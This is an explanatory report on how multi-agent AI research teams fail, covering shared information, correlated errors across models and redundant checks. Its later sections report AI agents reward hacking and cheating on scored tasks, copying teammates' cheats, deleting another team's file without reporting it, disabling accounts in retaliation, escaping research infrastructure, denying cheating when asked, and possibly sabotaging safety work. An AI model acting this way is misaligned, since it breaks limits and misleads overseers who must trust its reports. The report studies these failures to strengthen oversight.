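Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four agents discussed two options and voted, in scenarios such as hiring someone or buying a property. The researchers ran 400 decisions for each model. Groups running on Mythos 5, the strongest model tested, chose correctly about 85% of the time. Other models' groups were right only 17–36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

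Groups of weaker models did worse than a coin toss at choosing between two options, because the facts their agents shared pointed to the wrong one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did far better, but still failed about one time in seven on decisions that a single well-informed agent almost never got wrong. Later models may have improved further.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) investigates where such groups go wrong, using its own 65-task benchmark, HiddenBench. In one task, four agents must decide where to send people in an emergency, and one option is a city across a bridge. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. As in the two-point example, neither fact settles much until someone combines them. Across 15 models available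 in 2025, groups scored 30.1% on average, against 80.7% for single agents with complete information. Human groups also struggled. On three of the tasks, they scored 38.5% after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts.

Li and colleagues then made each agent disclose everything it knew in the first round. On 18 tasks, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups rose from 3.7% to 92.6%. The agents could evidently reason from the facts once they had them, but had failed to share them. Just telling them to share everything was much less effective, with an accuracy of 47% on three tasks.

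A short procedure worked almost as well as forced disclosure. For two rounds, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarized the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. This raised accuracy on the same 18 tasks to 80% for GPT-4.1 and to more than 70% for two Gemini models. Adding one dissenting agent was less dependable. It roughly doubled the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups, from 23% to 49%, but cut that of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 89% to 31%.

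Larger groups gained less from discussion. It improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, but the researchers used different tasks for different group sizes, and only a few tasks for most sizes. They also chose most tasks because GPT-4.1 agents could solve them with all the facts but not without them, so HiddenBench doesn't measure how often real projects contain hidden profiles.

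A research group could adopt the short procedure with almost no effort. Forced disclosure would be harder, because an agent that has read thousands of files can't usefully repeat everything in them and has to judge which facts might matter to someone else.

Adding an AI to a group may also make it harder for the people to combine what they know. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes an experiment by Nia Nixon and colleagues with 33 small groups of students, 16 of which included an AI teammate. The AI talked more than anyone else in its group and contributed the least new information, and the students became less responsive to each other. The AI was one of Google's smaller models, so a stronger one might have contributed more. Still, a research group that includes an AI agent in its meetings should probably have the people speak first.

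### When to believe the odd one out

Once a member mentions an unshared fact, the others have to decide whether to believe it. Anthropic tested this with an agent that had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a situation it could not observe. Four scripted "scouts" reported on overlapping parts of the situation, and one lied at a set rate. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but it could work this out from contradictions between reports. Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85% as that rate increased, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%.

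Making agents generally more sceptical would not solve both problems, because an agent that discounts whoever disagrees with the majority will do well against a lying scout but will also dismiss the one member who holds the decisive fact. Anthropic notes that human institutions make trust conditional. Courts, for example, discount testimony from people with something to gain but protect a lone witness. Agents usually meet without reputations and have "no colleague who remembers them".

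The two tests differ in whether other members could check a claim. The scouts' reports overlapped, so when one scout lied, others who had looked at the same thing could contradict it. In a hidden profile, nobody else has seen the unshared fact, so their failure to confirm it is not evidence against it. Before dismissing a claim that only one member makes, a group should ask whether anyone else was in a position to know. In AI research, the group can often also have a second agent open the same file.

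Agents can also misjudge each other when they don't know what the others have been told to do. Anthropic asked three agents to convert the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. All the models it tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and retaliated by disabling accounts and killing processes. The runs that ended well were often those in which agents realized that the others simply had conflicting instructions. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked out the others.

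### Having the facts and failing to act

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, October 2026) compared a single coordinator that served every user with teams in which each agent served a different user. One simulation was of a fully booked clinic, where fitting in an urgent patient meant moving a routine appointment. When information about a patient arrived in pieces over several calls, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents succeeded 70% of the time and the coordinator 85%.

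Missing information explained only part of that gap. For 80% of the urgent patients the Opus 5 teams failed, some agent had every relevant fact by the end. In 57% of cases, the agent that took the last action had them all but didn't make the booking. Opus 5 agents often chose a later date instead of moving a routine appointment. Missing information mattered more for teams using the weaker Sonnet 5, where a single agent had all the facts at some point for only 47% of the patients they failed.

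Communication did not always help either. Opus 5 teams whose members could not message each other did better in the clinic than teams whose members could (81% versus 69.5%). Both kinds of team had shared patient notes, which may have been a better place to record facts than messages.

In another simulation, agents placed a group order or booking, and one user had a special request. In 94–99% of cases, someone had sent the request to the agent placing the order, but in only 47–67% was it in that agent's context when it committed to the order. A log of sent messages would have suggested that the agent knew. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases, 46% succeeded without any changes, and 73% succeeded when the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. A research group could similarly block an agent from starting a large training run until it has read its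 messages.

Each agent in *Worse Together* had its own user to satisfy, so the results may exaggerate the difficulty for a team with a common goal. But Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found a related failure in teams with a shared goal in *Aligning AI Teams*. A manager agent and eight coding agents built software to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's software had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's software. The task also set a cost target that was incompatible with the safety target, so the teams were striking a worse balance between the two as well as missing problems. Agents tended to keep to their assigned parts even when they noticed harm. The teams did better with both a shared safety document and one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, but a group chat and mutual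 review did not reliably help.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 records of AI agents working in teams, using models from the era of GPT-4 and Claude 3. They identified 14 kinds of failure, grouped into poor system design, agents working at cross-purposes and inadequate checking. In September 2026, Shu, Zhang and colleagues, in *AgentWorld*, still found communication breakdowns and forgotten plans in teams of 3 to 20 agents. The best of the four models they tested, most of them small, completed 52% of the tasks.

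A group can also coordinate better without its members understanding more of each other's work. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game over 12 hours. Agents running on older models kept making conflicting changes to the code and then abandoning them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents did well while working on shared code. A manager who tracked accepted changes would have thought all the newer teams were well coordinated, even though agents in most of them knew little beyond their own files.

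### Would one agent with all the facts be better?

If the relevant material fits in one agent's context, giving it all to one agent is probably the best default, because that agent doesn't need to find out what other agents know. The single agents in the hidden-profile tests were much more accurate than the groups, and dividing the work often brings little benefit on other tasks. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Lin (2026) compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent using the same model and tools, and at most one did better on average.

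However, a HiddenBench task contains about a dozen short facts, while a research project may involve millions of lines of code and logs. An agent with enough context to hold them all might still overlook the two lines that matter. It would also read them over days or weeks, and might interpret later facts in light of an early conclusion, as people do. The hidden-profile tests don't measure the effect of early conclusions, since the single agent gets all its facts at once.

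Some information also never reaches the agent. A researcher may not have written down a doubt, or the organization may restrict access, as the company in the two-point example did with its test questions. Letting a separate agent compare those questions with the training data would be safer than showing them to the agent that chooses the data. Even if one agent understood the whole project, the people responsible for it might not.

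The other problem is the loss of independent perspectives, though copies of one model may have fewer to lose than a human team. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their working copy of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, more than half built one of the same two kinds of program. Dividing information among four copies of a model can therefore cause all the difficulties of dividing it among four people, with much less variety of perspective.

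But separate searches can still find different things. Anthropic had 45 Mythos Preview agents look for security flaws in 15 software projects and share their findings on a forum. The group found 266 flaws. Agents working independently, with about a quarter as much computation, found 21, including nine that the group had missed. Some of this variety came from the people who assigned the work, because Anthropic told the independent agents which parts of the code to search but let the group choose for itself.

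A research group could have one agent combine all the evidence, and give the same evidence to a few other agents without telling them the first agent's conclusion. Any disagreement would show a manager where to look. Agreement would be harder to interpret, especially if all the agents ran on the same model and had read the same files.

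## Why several checks can miss the same error

When an error gets through, organizations often add another check. The new check helps less if it tends to miss the same errors as the old ones.

Suppose three checks each miss 10% of errors. If they are independent, an error that gets past one check is no more likely than any other to get past the next. The chance that it gets past all three is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But suppose a fifth of each check's misses come from a weakness that all three share. The chance is then about

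βp + ((1 − β)p)³

Here *p* is the chance that a single check misses an error (0.1), and β is the fraction of those misses that come from the shared weakness (0.2). The first term is the chance that the shared weakness makes all three checks miss the error. The second is the chance that all three miss it for separate reasons, so it is the chance for one check, (1 − β)*p*, cubed. The total is 0.02 + 0.08³, or about 2.05%, which is about twenty times the chance if the checks were independent.

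Adding a fourth check raises the exponent from three to four, which lowers the total risk only to 2.004%. If the checks were fully independent, a fourth would cut the risk to a tenth of what it was with three. Adding more checks cannot bring the total below 2%, but halving β lowers it to about 1.1% with the original three.

Reliability engineers call this a beta-factor model and the joint failure a *common-cause failure*. The model is crude because it assumes a shared weakness defeats either every check or none. The evaluation team in the two-point example came close to the case where every check fails. It ran the benchmark several times, which ruled out luck, but every run used the same 70 leaked questions.

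### Twenty-seven programs for one decision

In 1978, computer scientists proposed *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the majority will hardly ever be wrong. Knight and Leveson tested whether versions do fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

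Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simplified missile-defence system. Each program had to evaluate 15 conditions from radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests in an earlier experiment.

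Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on a software-engineering blog, calculates that if the programs had failed independently at the same rates, at least two would have failed together on 127 inputs.

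About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the common ones turned up at both universities. For instance, to find out whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle they form at one of the points. The angle is 180° if that point is between the other two and 0° if it is at one end. More than one student tested for only one of these cases. The students had not copied from each other, but some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong in the same way.

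Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several former students objected that Knight and Leveson's experiment was a small class project with inadequate testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their own experiment, in which six versions contained 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that independence depends on when programs fail, and that two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no sign that their critics had tested for this. The results of a later NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, in which one of the critics took part, were also inconsistent with independence.

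Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument, but they showed only that the programs did not fail independently. Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, while a majority of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, a majority would have failed on about one input.

The experiment could settle the question because the failures were common enough to count. US aviation regulators expect critical aircraft systems to fail no more than about once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at that level.

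Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the initial tests. On 429 of a million inputs, at least two of these 48 failed together, compared with an expected 115. Many had made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, but a much smaller circle will hold the points if they form a long, flat triangle.

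Using different programming languages often made no difference. Among 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Majority voting among three programs did help, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and voting always overruled it. The worst trios still failed on 419 inputs because most of their members shared a fault, which voting cannot correct.

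### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how hundreds of models answered the multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the wrong answers, they would have agreed 33% of the time. On the other leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so similarities between the models don't explain all of the excess agreement. Whatever the cause, an AI judge that would have made the same mistake is likely to mark it as correct.

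The obvious remedy is to use a reviewer from a different company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana tested how well this works in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (November 2026), by having pairs of models judge the same true and false claims. They call it *false agreement* when both models accept a false claim, and calculate its rate as

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

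where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the two models accept false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are independent. If each model accepts 10% of false claims, independent models would both accept 1% of them. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family, which would raise that to 4.2%. The average between different families was 0.26, which gives 3.3%. In the common-cause formula, these figures correspond to a β of nearly 0.4 and nearly 0.3, so the fifth assumed at the start of this section looks optimistic.

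The measured benefit of mixing families was even smaller. Pairs of models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and pairs from different families both accepted 8.9%. Those verdicts came from the models' internal activity. A second method of reading that activity reversed the order, giving 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a research group choosing a second reviewer should probably pay more attention to its accuracy than to who made it.

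Stronger models seem to make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found this even after allowing for shared developers and designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate models' mistakes overlapped more than their accuracy alone would produce, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. But both studies used multiple-choice tests and models that are now old. Errors in an answer key could also explain part of the pattern, because two good models would both give the right answer and be marked wrong.

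Even if the trend continues, better models may still share fewer errors in total. Suppose two models each miss 10% of errors, with a correlation of 0.3. By the formula above, both miss 3.7%. If their successors each miss 5%, with a correlation of 0.5, both miss 2.6%. The second check is still less useful than before, because it catches less than half of the errors the first model misses, down from 63%.

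Larger panels run into the same limit. For *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with the majority view of 100 people as the standard. Kohli calculated how many independent judges would carry the same information:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The nine model judges had an average correlation (φ) of 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the figure above 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. Human annotators did better, at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across three datasets, but people had also supplied the answers used for scoring. The sentences were often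 ambiguous, so some of the answers counted as shared model errors may have been defensible readings.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often all the models in a large pool fail on the same problem. All 67 models got the same 17 of 330 maths problems wrong (5.2%), and all 18 models in a programming test failed the same 5 of 63 problems (7.9%). The correlations between pairs of models would have predicted that all 67 would fail on only about 2% of the maths problems. An organization that compares its reviewers' errors only in pairs could therefore overestimate how many errors the whole panel will catch.

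At least one model answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions correctly. But when Chen removed the answer options from 79 such questions, all the models got the same ten wrong. When there are options, some model in a large pool will guess right by luck, but this is little help to someone who doesn't know which model that is. Reviewing research is more like answering without options. However, Chen counted any wrong answer as a failure, so the models may have given different wrong answers to these ten questions, and that disagreement would have warned a user that something was wrong.

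### Reviewers who read the same summary

Human reviewers also make the same mistakes without consulting one another. In the 1986 experiment, a program written by someone with more than ten years of professional experience failed on some of the same inputs as a program written by a student with none. An organization can make this problem much worse by giving all its reviewers the same AI-written summary.

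Suppose that when something is wrong with a project, the summary omits the crucial fact 10% of the time, and each reviewer misses 10% of the problems it does reveal. A single reviewer would miss 19% of problems. Three reviewers working separately would miss 10.1%, and a hundred would still miss 10%. In the two-point example, the summary did not name the website, so a committee of managers would have approved the data as the one manager did.

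These percentages are invented, and no one seems to have directly measured how much a shared AI summary increases reviewers' joint errors. The nearest evidence comes from the hidden-profile experiments, where shared facts led whole groups to the wrong option. An organization could avoid some of these errors by giving one reviewer the summary, another the agent's logs and a third the raw results, and by collecting their opinions before they talk. This would take more time than having all three read the summary, but the second and third reviewers add little if they read only what the first one read.

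### When another check makes things worse

The formulas so far assume that adding a check does not change the existing ones. This assumption is often false when people do the checking. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to post more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure through common-mode errors, social shirking and overcompensation.

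Sagan uses the term *common-mode error* for a fault in one part that brings down the rest. For example, a guard who secretly works for the attackers could bring down the rest of the force. If each guard has a 0.1% chance of working for the attackers, a force of 10 has about a 1% chance of including such a guard, and a force of 50 has about a 5% chance. Similarly, each AI reviewer with permission to change the code it reviews adds another way for the code to go wrong.

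*Social shirking* means that people take less care when they know someone else is also checking. It has to be severe to cancel out the benefit of extra reviewers. If one careful reviewer misses 10% of errors, two relaxed reviewers do worse only if each misses more than 32%, since 0.32 × 0.32 is about 0.1. Three relaxed reviewers do worse only if each misses more than 46%.

*Overcompensation* means taking greater risks because the safeguards seem strong. Suppose a team's agents make 1,000 errors a month, and a single check lets 100 of them through. The team adds two more checks and expects one error a month to get through, but about 20 do because the checks share a weakness. If the team feels safe enough to let its agents do ten times as much work, about 200 errors will get through each month, twice as many as before it added the checks.

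Replies to Sagan mostly extended the argument. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards, unlike spare machine parts, affect each other's performance, and added that the same problem arises wherever an organization decides how many people to assign to a safety-critical task. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a growing security force and found support for two of the three mechanisms. Common-mode errors could make the system less secure, and shirking wasted effort and made the common-mode problem worse. Overcompensation did not make the system backfire, but that result depends on the simulation's assumptions about how much extra risk people take. People could take much more risk in AI research because starting more agents is so easy.

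### Ways to make checks more independent

A new check helps most when it does not depend on whatever the existing checks have in common. The table compares four ways to achieve this.

| Method | What the checks may still share | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Use a different AI model | Training text, instructions, the material under review | Direct but modest. Gorbett and colleagues found little reduction in false agreement. In one of Chen's tests, mixed panels of similarly accurate models beat repeated answers from the best model by about 2.7 percentage points. |
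| Use different data | The same idea of what to test for | Suggestive. Anthropic's agents found nine security flaws that a larger group had missed, after people assigned them separate parts of the code. |
| Rerun the analysis from raw data | The specification, and faults in the data | Mixed case histories. A hand calculation for *Mars Climate Orbiter* repeated the programmers' mistake, while the spacecraft's own calculation was right. |
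| Measure something physical | Conditions that affect every instrument | Good case histories but no controlled comparison. Depth and radar can expose a compass error that three bearings miss. |

The 1986 experiment itself provides the best evidence for an outside standard. Knight and Leveson could recognize shared failures only because they had the 28th program to compare with. Two earlier experiments had treated an answer as correct whenever two versions agreed, so they could not have detected a shared error. Even an outside standard needs scrutiny, since Knight and Leveson acknowledged a small possibility that all 28 programs had the same fault.

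Physical instruments can also fail together. Ice blocked the airspeed probes on Air France 447 at nearly the same time, and Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed after a single vibration damaged all three parts of a triple-redundant system. For most AI research, the closest thing to a physical measurement is trying the finished model on its intended work. That is slow and expensive, so a group would have to reserve it for its most important results.

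Reruns from raw data are easier when agents can do them, but the person who orders one should write a new description of the question instead of reusing the original agent's instructions. Some of the coding agents' failures in the repeat of the 1986 experiment came from an ambiguity in the specification, and a rerun with the same wording could fail for the same reason.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. The test exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the dataset. But it cannot detect an error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

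A research group can measure its own shared weaknesses more directly by planting known errors in its projects and counting how many get past every check. This takes many errors. Chen found no multiple-choice question that defeated every model in 130 attempts, but the true rate could still be as high as 3%. To show with reasonable confidence that fewer than 0.1% of errors get past all its checks, a group would need to plant about 3,000 and catch every one. The result would apply only to the kinds of error the group had thought to plant.

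## How misaligned behaviour can pass separate local checks

The estimates of shared weaknesses treated errors as accidents unrelated to the checks. Faults from misaligned behaviour can depend on what the checks cover. Suppose one agent forgets to run a slow test, and another skips it because it expects to fail it. Both leave the same gap, but only the second agent has a reason to leave it where nobody will look.

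Correcting an accidental fault usually ends the problem, but if the fault serves an agent's aim, the aim remains and may lead to another fault. The agent may also report the work as a success, either because it met the target as written or because an honest report would defeat the aim. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test for the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of how AI models behave. An agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report, so a manager who checked only the free space would have been satisfied.

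### Why faults gather at the weakest check

Suppose a pipeline has four stages, each with a check that can catch only that stage's faults. Three of the checks catch 90% of the faults at their stage, and the fourth catches 20%. If faults are equally common at every stage, the checks catch 72.5% of them overall. If an agent puts all its faults in the fourth stage, the checks catch only 20%, and nearly three times as many get through.

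| Catch rates at the four stages | Randomly placed faults caught | Faults at the weakest stage caught |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90%, 20% | 72.5% | 20% |
| 99%, 99%, 99%, 20% | 79.25% | 20% |
| 90%, 90%, 90%, 60% | 82.5% | 60% |
| 72.5% at every stage | 72.5% | 72.5% |

Improving the three good checks would catch more accidental faults but wouldn't help against an agent that targets the weak one. Making all four checks equally good, with the same average as before, would catch just as many accidental faults and more than three times as many deliberate ones. That may be hard to do, because the weakest stage is often weak for a reason, such as nobody knowing how to check an interpretation of results.

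Over many rounds, training that rewards runs for passing the checks could concentrate faults at the stage with the weakest check, even if no person or agent planned it and the agent doesn't know which check is weakest. Of 400 faults spread evenly over the stages, 110 get through, and 80 of those come from the weakest stage, so 73% of the faults that training reinforces will be at that stage.

An agent that can keep trying is also more likely to get a fault past the checks. Even a check that catches 90% of faults has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of missing at least one in ten independent attempts. But repeated attempts also make the agent more likely to be caught. Even at the weakest stage, where the check catches only 20% of faults, the team has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of catching at least one in ten. Correcting only that fault would treat it as an accident. The team would do better to stop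 the agent and re-examine the rest of its work, beginning with the stages where the checks are poor.

Catching a fault may not be enough if other agents have seen it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six leading models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat pass, 94% also cheated, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". On a new problem, with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Vaid told some agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, which may have encouraged them to cheat, so the differences between groups are more informative than the rates. Still, a research group should probably remove rejected cheats from its agents' shared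 notes and keep them where only people can read them.

After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it strengthened and tested its defences. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the agents had also hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, and that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold. OpenAI paused training again in September after another escape, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). The two escapes may have had different causes, but the first round of improvements was not enough to prevent the second.

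### What a check of one part cannot establish

In the two-point example, 70 of the test questions came from a website that was also in the training data. This contaminates the data only for that test, and the same file would be fine if the company measured science with other questions. A check of the data alone must give the same result in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them, however careful the data team is. A check of the test alone has the same limitation. If the agent had reworded the exercises on purpose, it would have done so where the catch rate was zero.

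A similar problem arises when limits apply to each agent but not to their combined use. Ten agents that may each use 5% of a computer cluster can together take half of it while each stays within its limit. Checks on individual agents don't measure the total, so somebody has to add up the shares.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic's April 2026 study, in which Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap and two researchers closed 23%, also gives a detailed picture of agents pursuing a score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The weak model that supervised a stronger one stood in for people who may one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. The measure was the share of the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

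PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The teacher is the weak model, the student is the strong model it supervised, and the ceiling is the strong model trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 0.75.

The two researchers reached 0.23 by tuning four existing methods. The agents, which shared their findings and code, reached 0.97, but they could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set, which is data for choosing between methods. A method chosen by its test score will usually look somewhat better than it is.

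Results elsewhere were mixed. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still double the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a percentage point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they applied the method poorly, but also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents started with.

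Some of the agents also exploited the score. On the mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and had the strong model choose it, ignoring the teacher. On the coding problems, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Others got some of the test answers from the scoring service, or trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the one with the best score. If scores from different starting points have a standard deviation of one point, the best of 100 will be about 2.5 points above average by luck alone.

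Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified the mathematics and coding entries that bypassed the problem. None of the researchers had predicted the exploits, and when they closed some of the loopholes, the agents found others. Limiting submissions suppressed these exploits only when the limit was about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

The researchers had built a second test from different material to catch methods that worked only on the original data. On mathematics and coding, some methods that relied on shortcuts passed this test too, presumably because the same shortcuts existed there. This is a common-cause failure, and a third test of the same kind might have had the same weakness. Anyone who read the method could see that the student ignored its teacher and so did not solve the problem of learning from one, but no one could tell this from the score.

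In a later study, Anthropic had Claude agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models, such as deception and flattery. The best methods transferred better than in the earlier study, working on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. A separate Claude read about 1,600 records of the agents' work and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4%. If attempts are independent, a project with 100 such records would have a 91% chance of containing at least one attempt.

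### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. An agent counts as cheating if it interferes with how its work is scored, meets the goal by a route that defeats the goal's purpose, or oversteps a limit it should have respected.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
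| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The confidence intervals are wide. Faisal gives 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so the order near the top is uncertain, but the gap between top and bottom is far too large to be chance. The fall from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 suggests that developers can reduce cheating considerably from one version to the next. These rates may not apply to a research group's own tasks, but if they did, agents completing 1,000 tasks a day would cheat on 8 of them at Astra's rate and 41 at Fable's.

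Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a dependable check either. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of them would not admit to cheating when asked. AISI had not prompted any model to cheat. It counted an action as cheating if the action went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. The automated monitor that counted these actions may have missed some, so AISI treats its cheating rates as minimums.

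### Score-seeking or a sign of sabotage

On the milder reading of this evidence, training rewards high scores and agents have learned to get them however they can. The exploits in Anthropic's April study fit this reading well, since every one of them raised the score. Careless score-seeking can still do a lot of damage. According to Faisal, the OpenAI agents behind the July incident were looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer of a cybersecurity test.

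Others think that today's cheating foreshadows deliberate sabotage, in which an agent damages research to serve an aim of its own. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, expresses a version of this worry. Faisal supports it by citing Anthropic research from August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment. The AI news site The Decoder also reports that some of the models in AISI's tests recognized the rules and broke them anyway. Breaking rules in this way is hard to call careless, although an agent may do it just to get a better score.

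If an agent's faults gain it nothing, or even lower its score, but keep favouring the same outcome, that would suggest it is pursuing that outcome rather than a high score. For example, its mistakes might repeatedly make a safety measure look unnecessary. Avoiding checks is weaker evidence, because a score-seeking agent also loses by getting caught.

Researchers could look for sabotage of safety work by comparing fault rates on pairs of tasks that are equally difficult and scored in the same way. In each pair, one result would help people control AI systems and the other would have no bearing on control. If the AI is only seeking high scores, its fault rate should be about the same on both kinds of task. If it is sabotaging safety work, it should produce more faults on the control-related tasks. Researchers would need about 550 tasks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference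 between fault rates of 4% and 8%.

Finding no difference would be weaker evidence, since a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites an Anthropic study of Claude Mythos Preview in which readings of the model's internal activity showed signs that it recognized the test in 29% of test records, though the model mentioned this in only about 1%.

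For now, score-seeking explains the evidence better, because in nearly all of these cases the agent gained a higher score or finished its task. But most of these studies looked for cheating on scored tasks, so they were unlikely to find sabotage that brought no such gain. The two readings also call for different remedies, since better scoring would reduce score-seeking but do little about an agent willing to give up points.

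### Why safety research is more exposed

Lermen argues that automation favours capability research because its results are easier to check. A program passes its tests or fails them, and a model can't easily fake a solution to a hard problem. Researchers have no comparable measure of honesty or willingness to accept correction, and a dishonest model can appear honest throughout a test. The two-point gain shows that the contrast isn't absolute, but safety research probably has more stages like the one with the 20% check. If agents introduce 100 faults into each field, and checks catch 90 in capability research but only 50 in safety research, five times as many remain in the safety work.

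Those faults may also last longer. Researchers usually discover a mistaken capability result when the finished model performs worse than expected. A study that wrongly finds a model safe gives nobody a reason to repeat it, and the mistake may go unnoticed until the model does harm.

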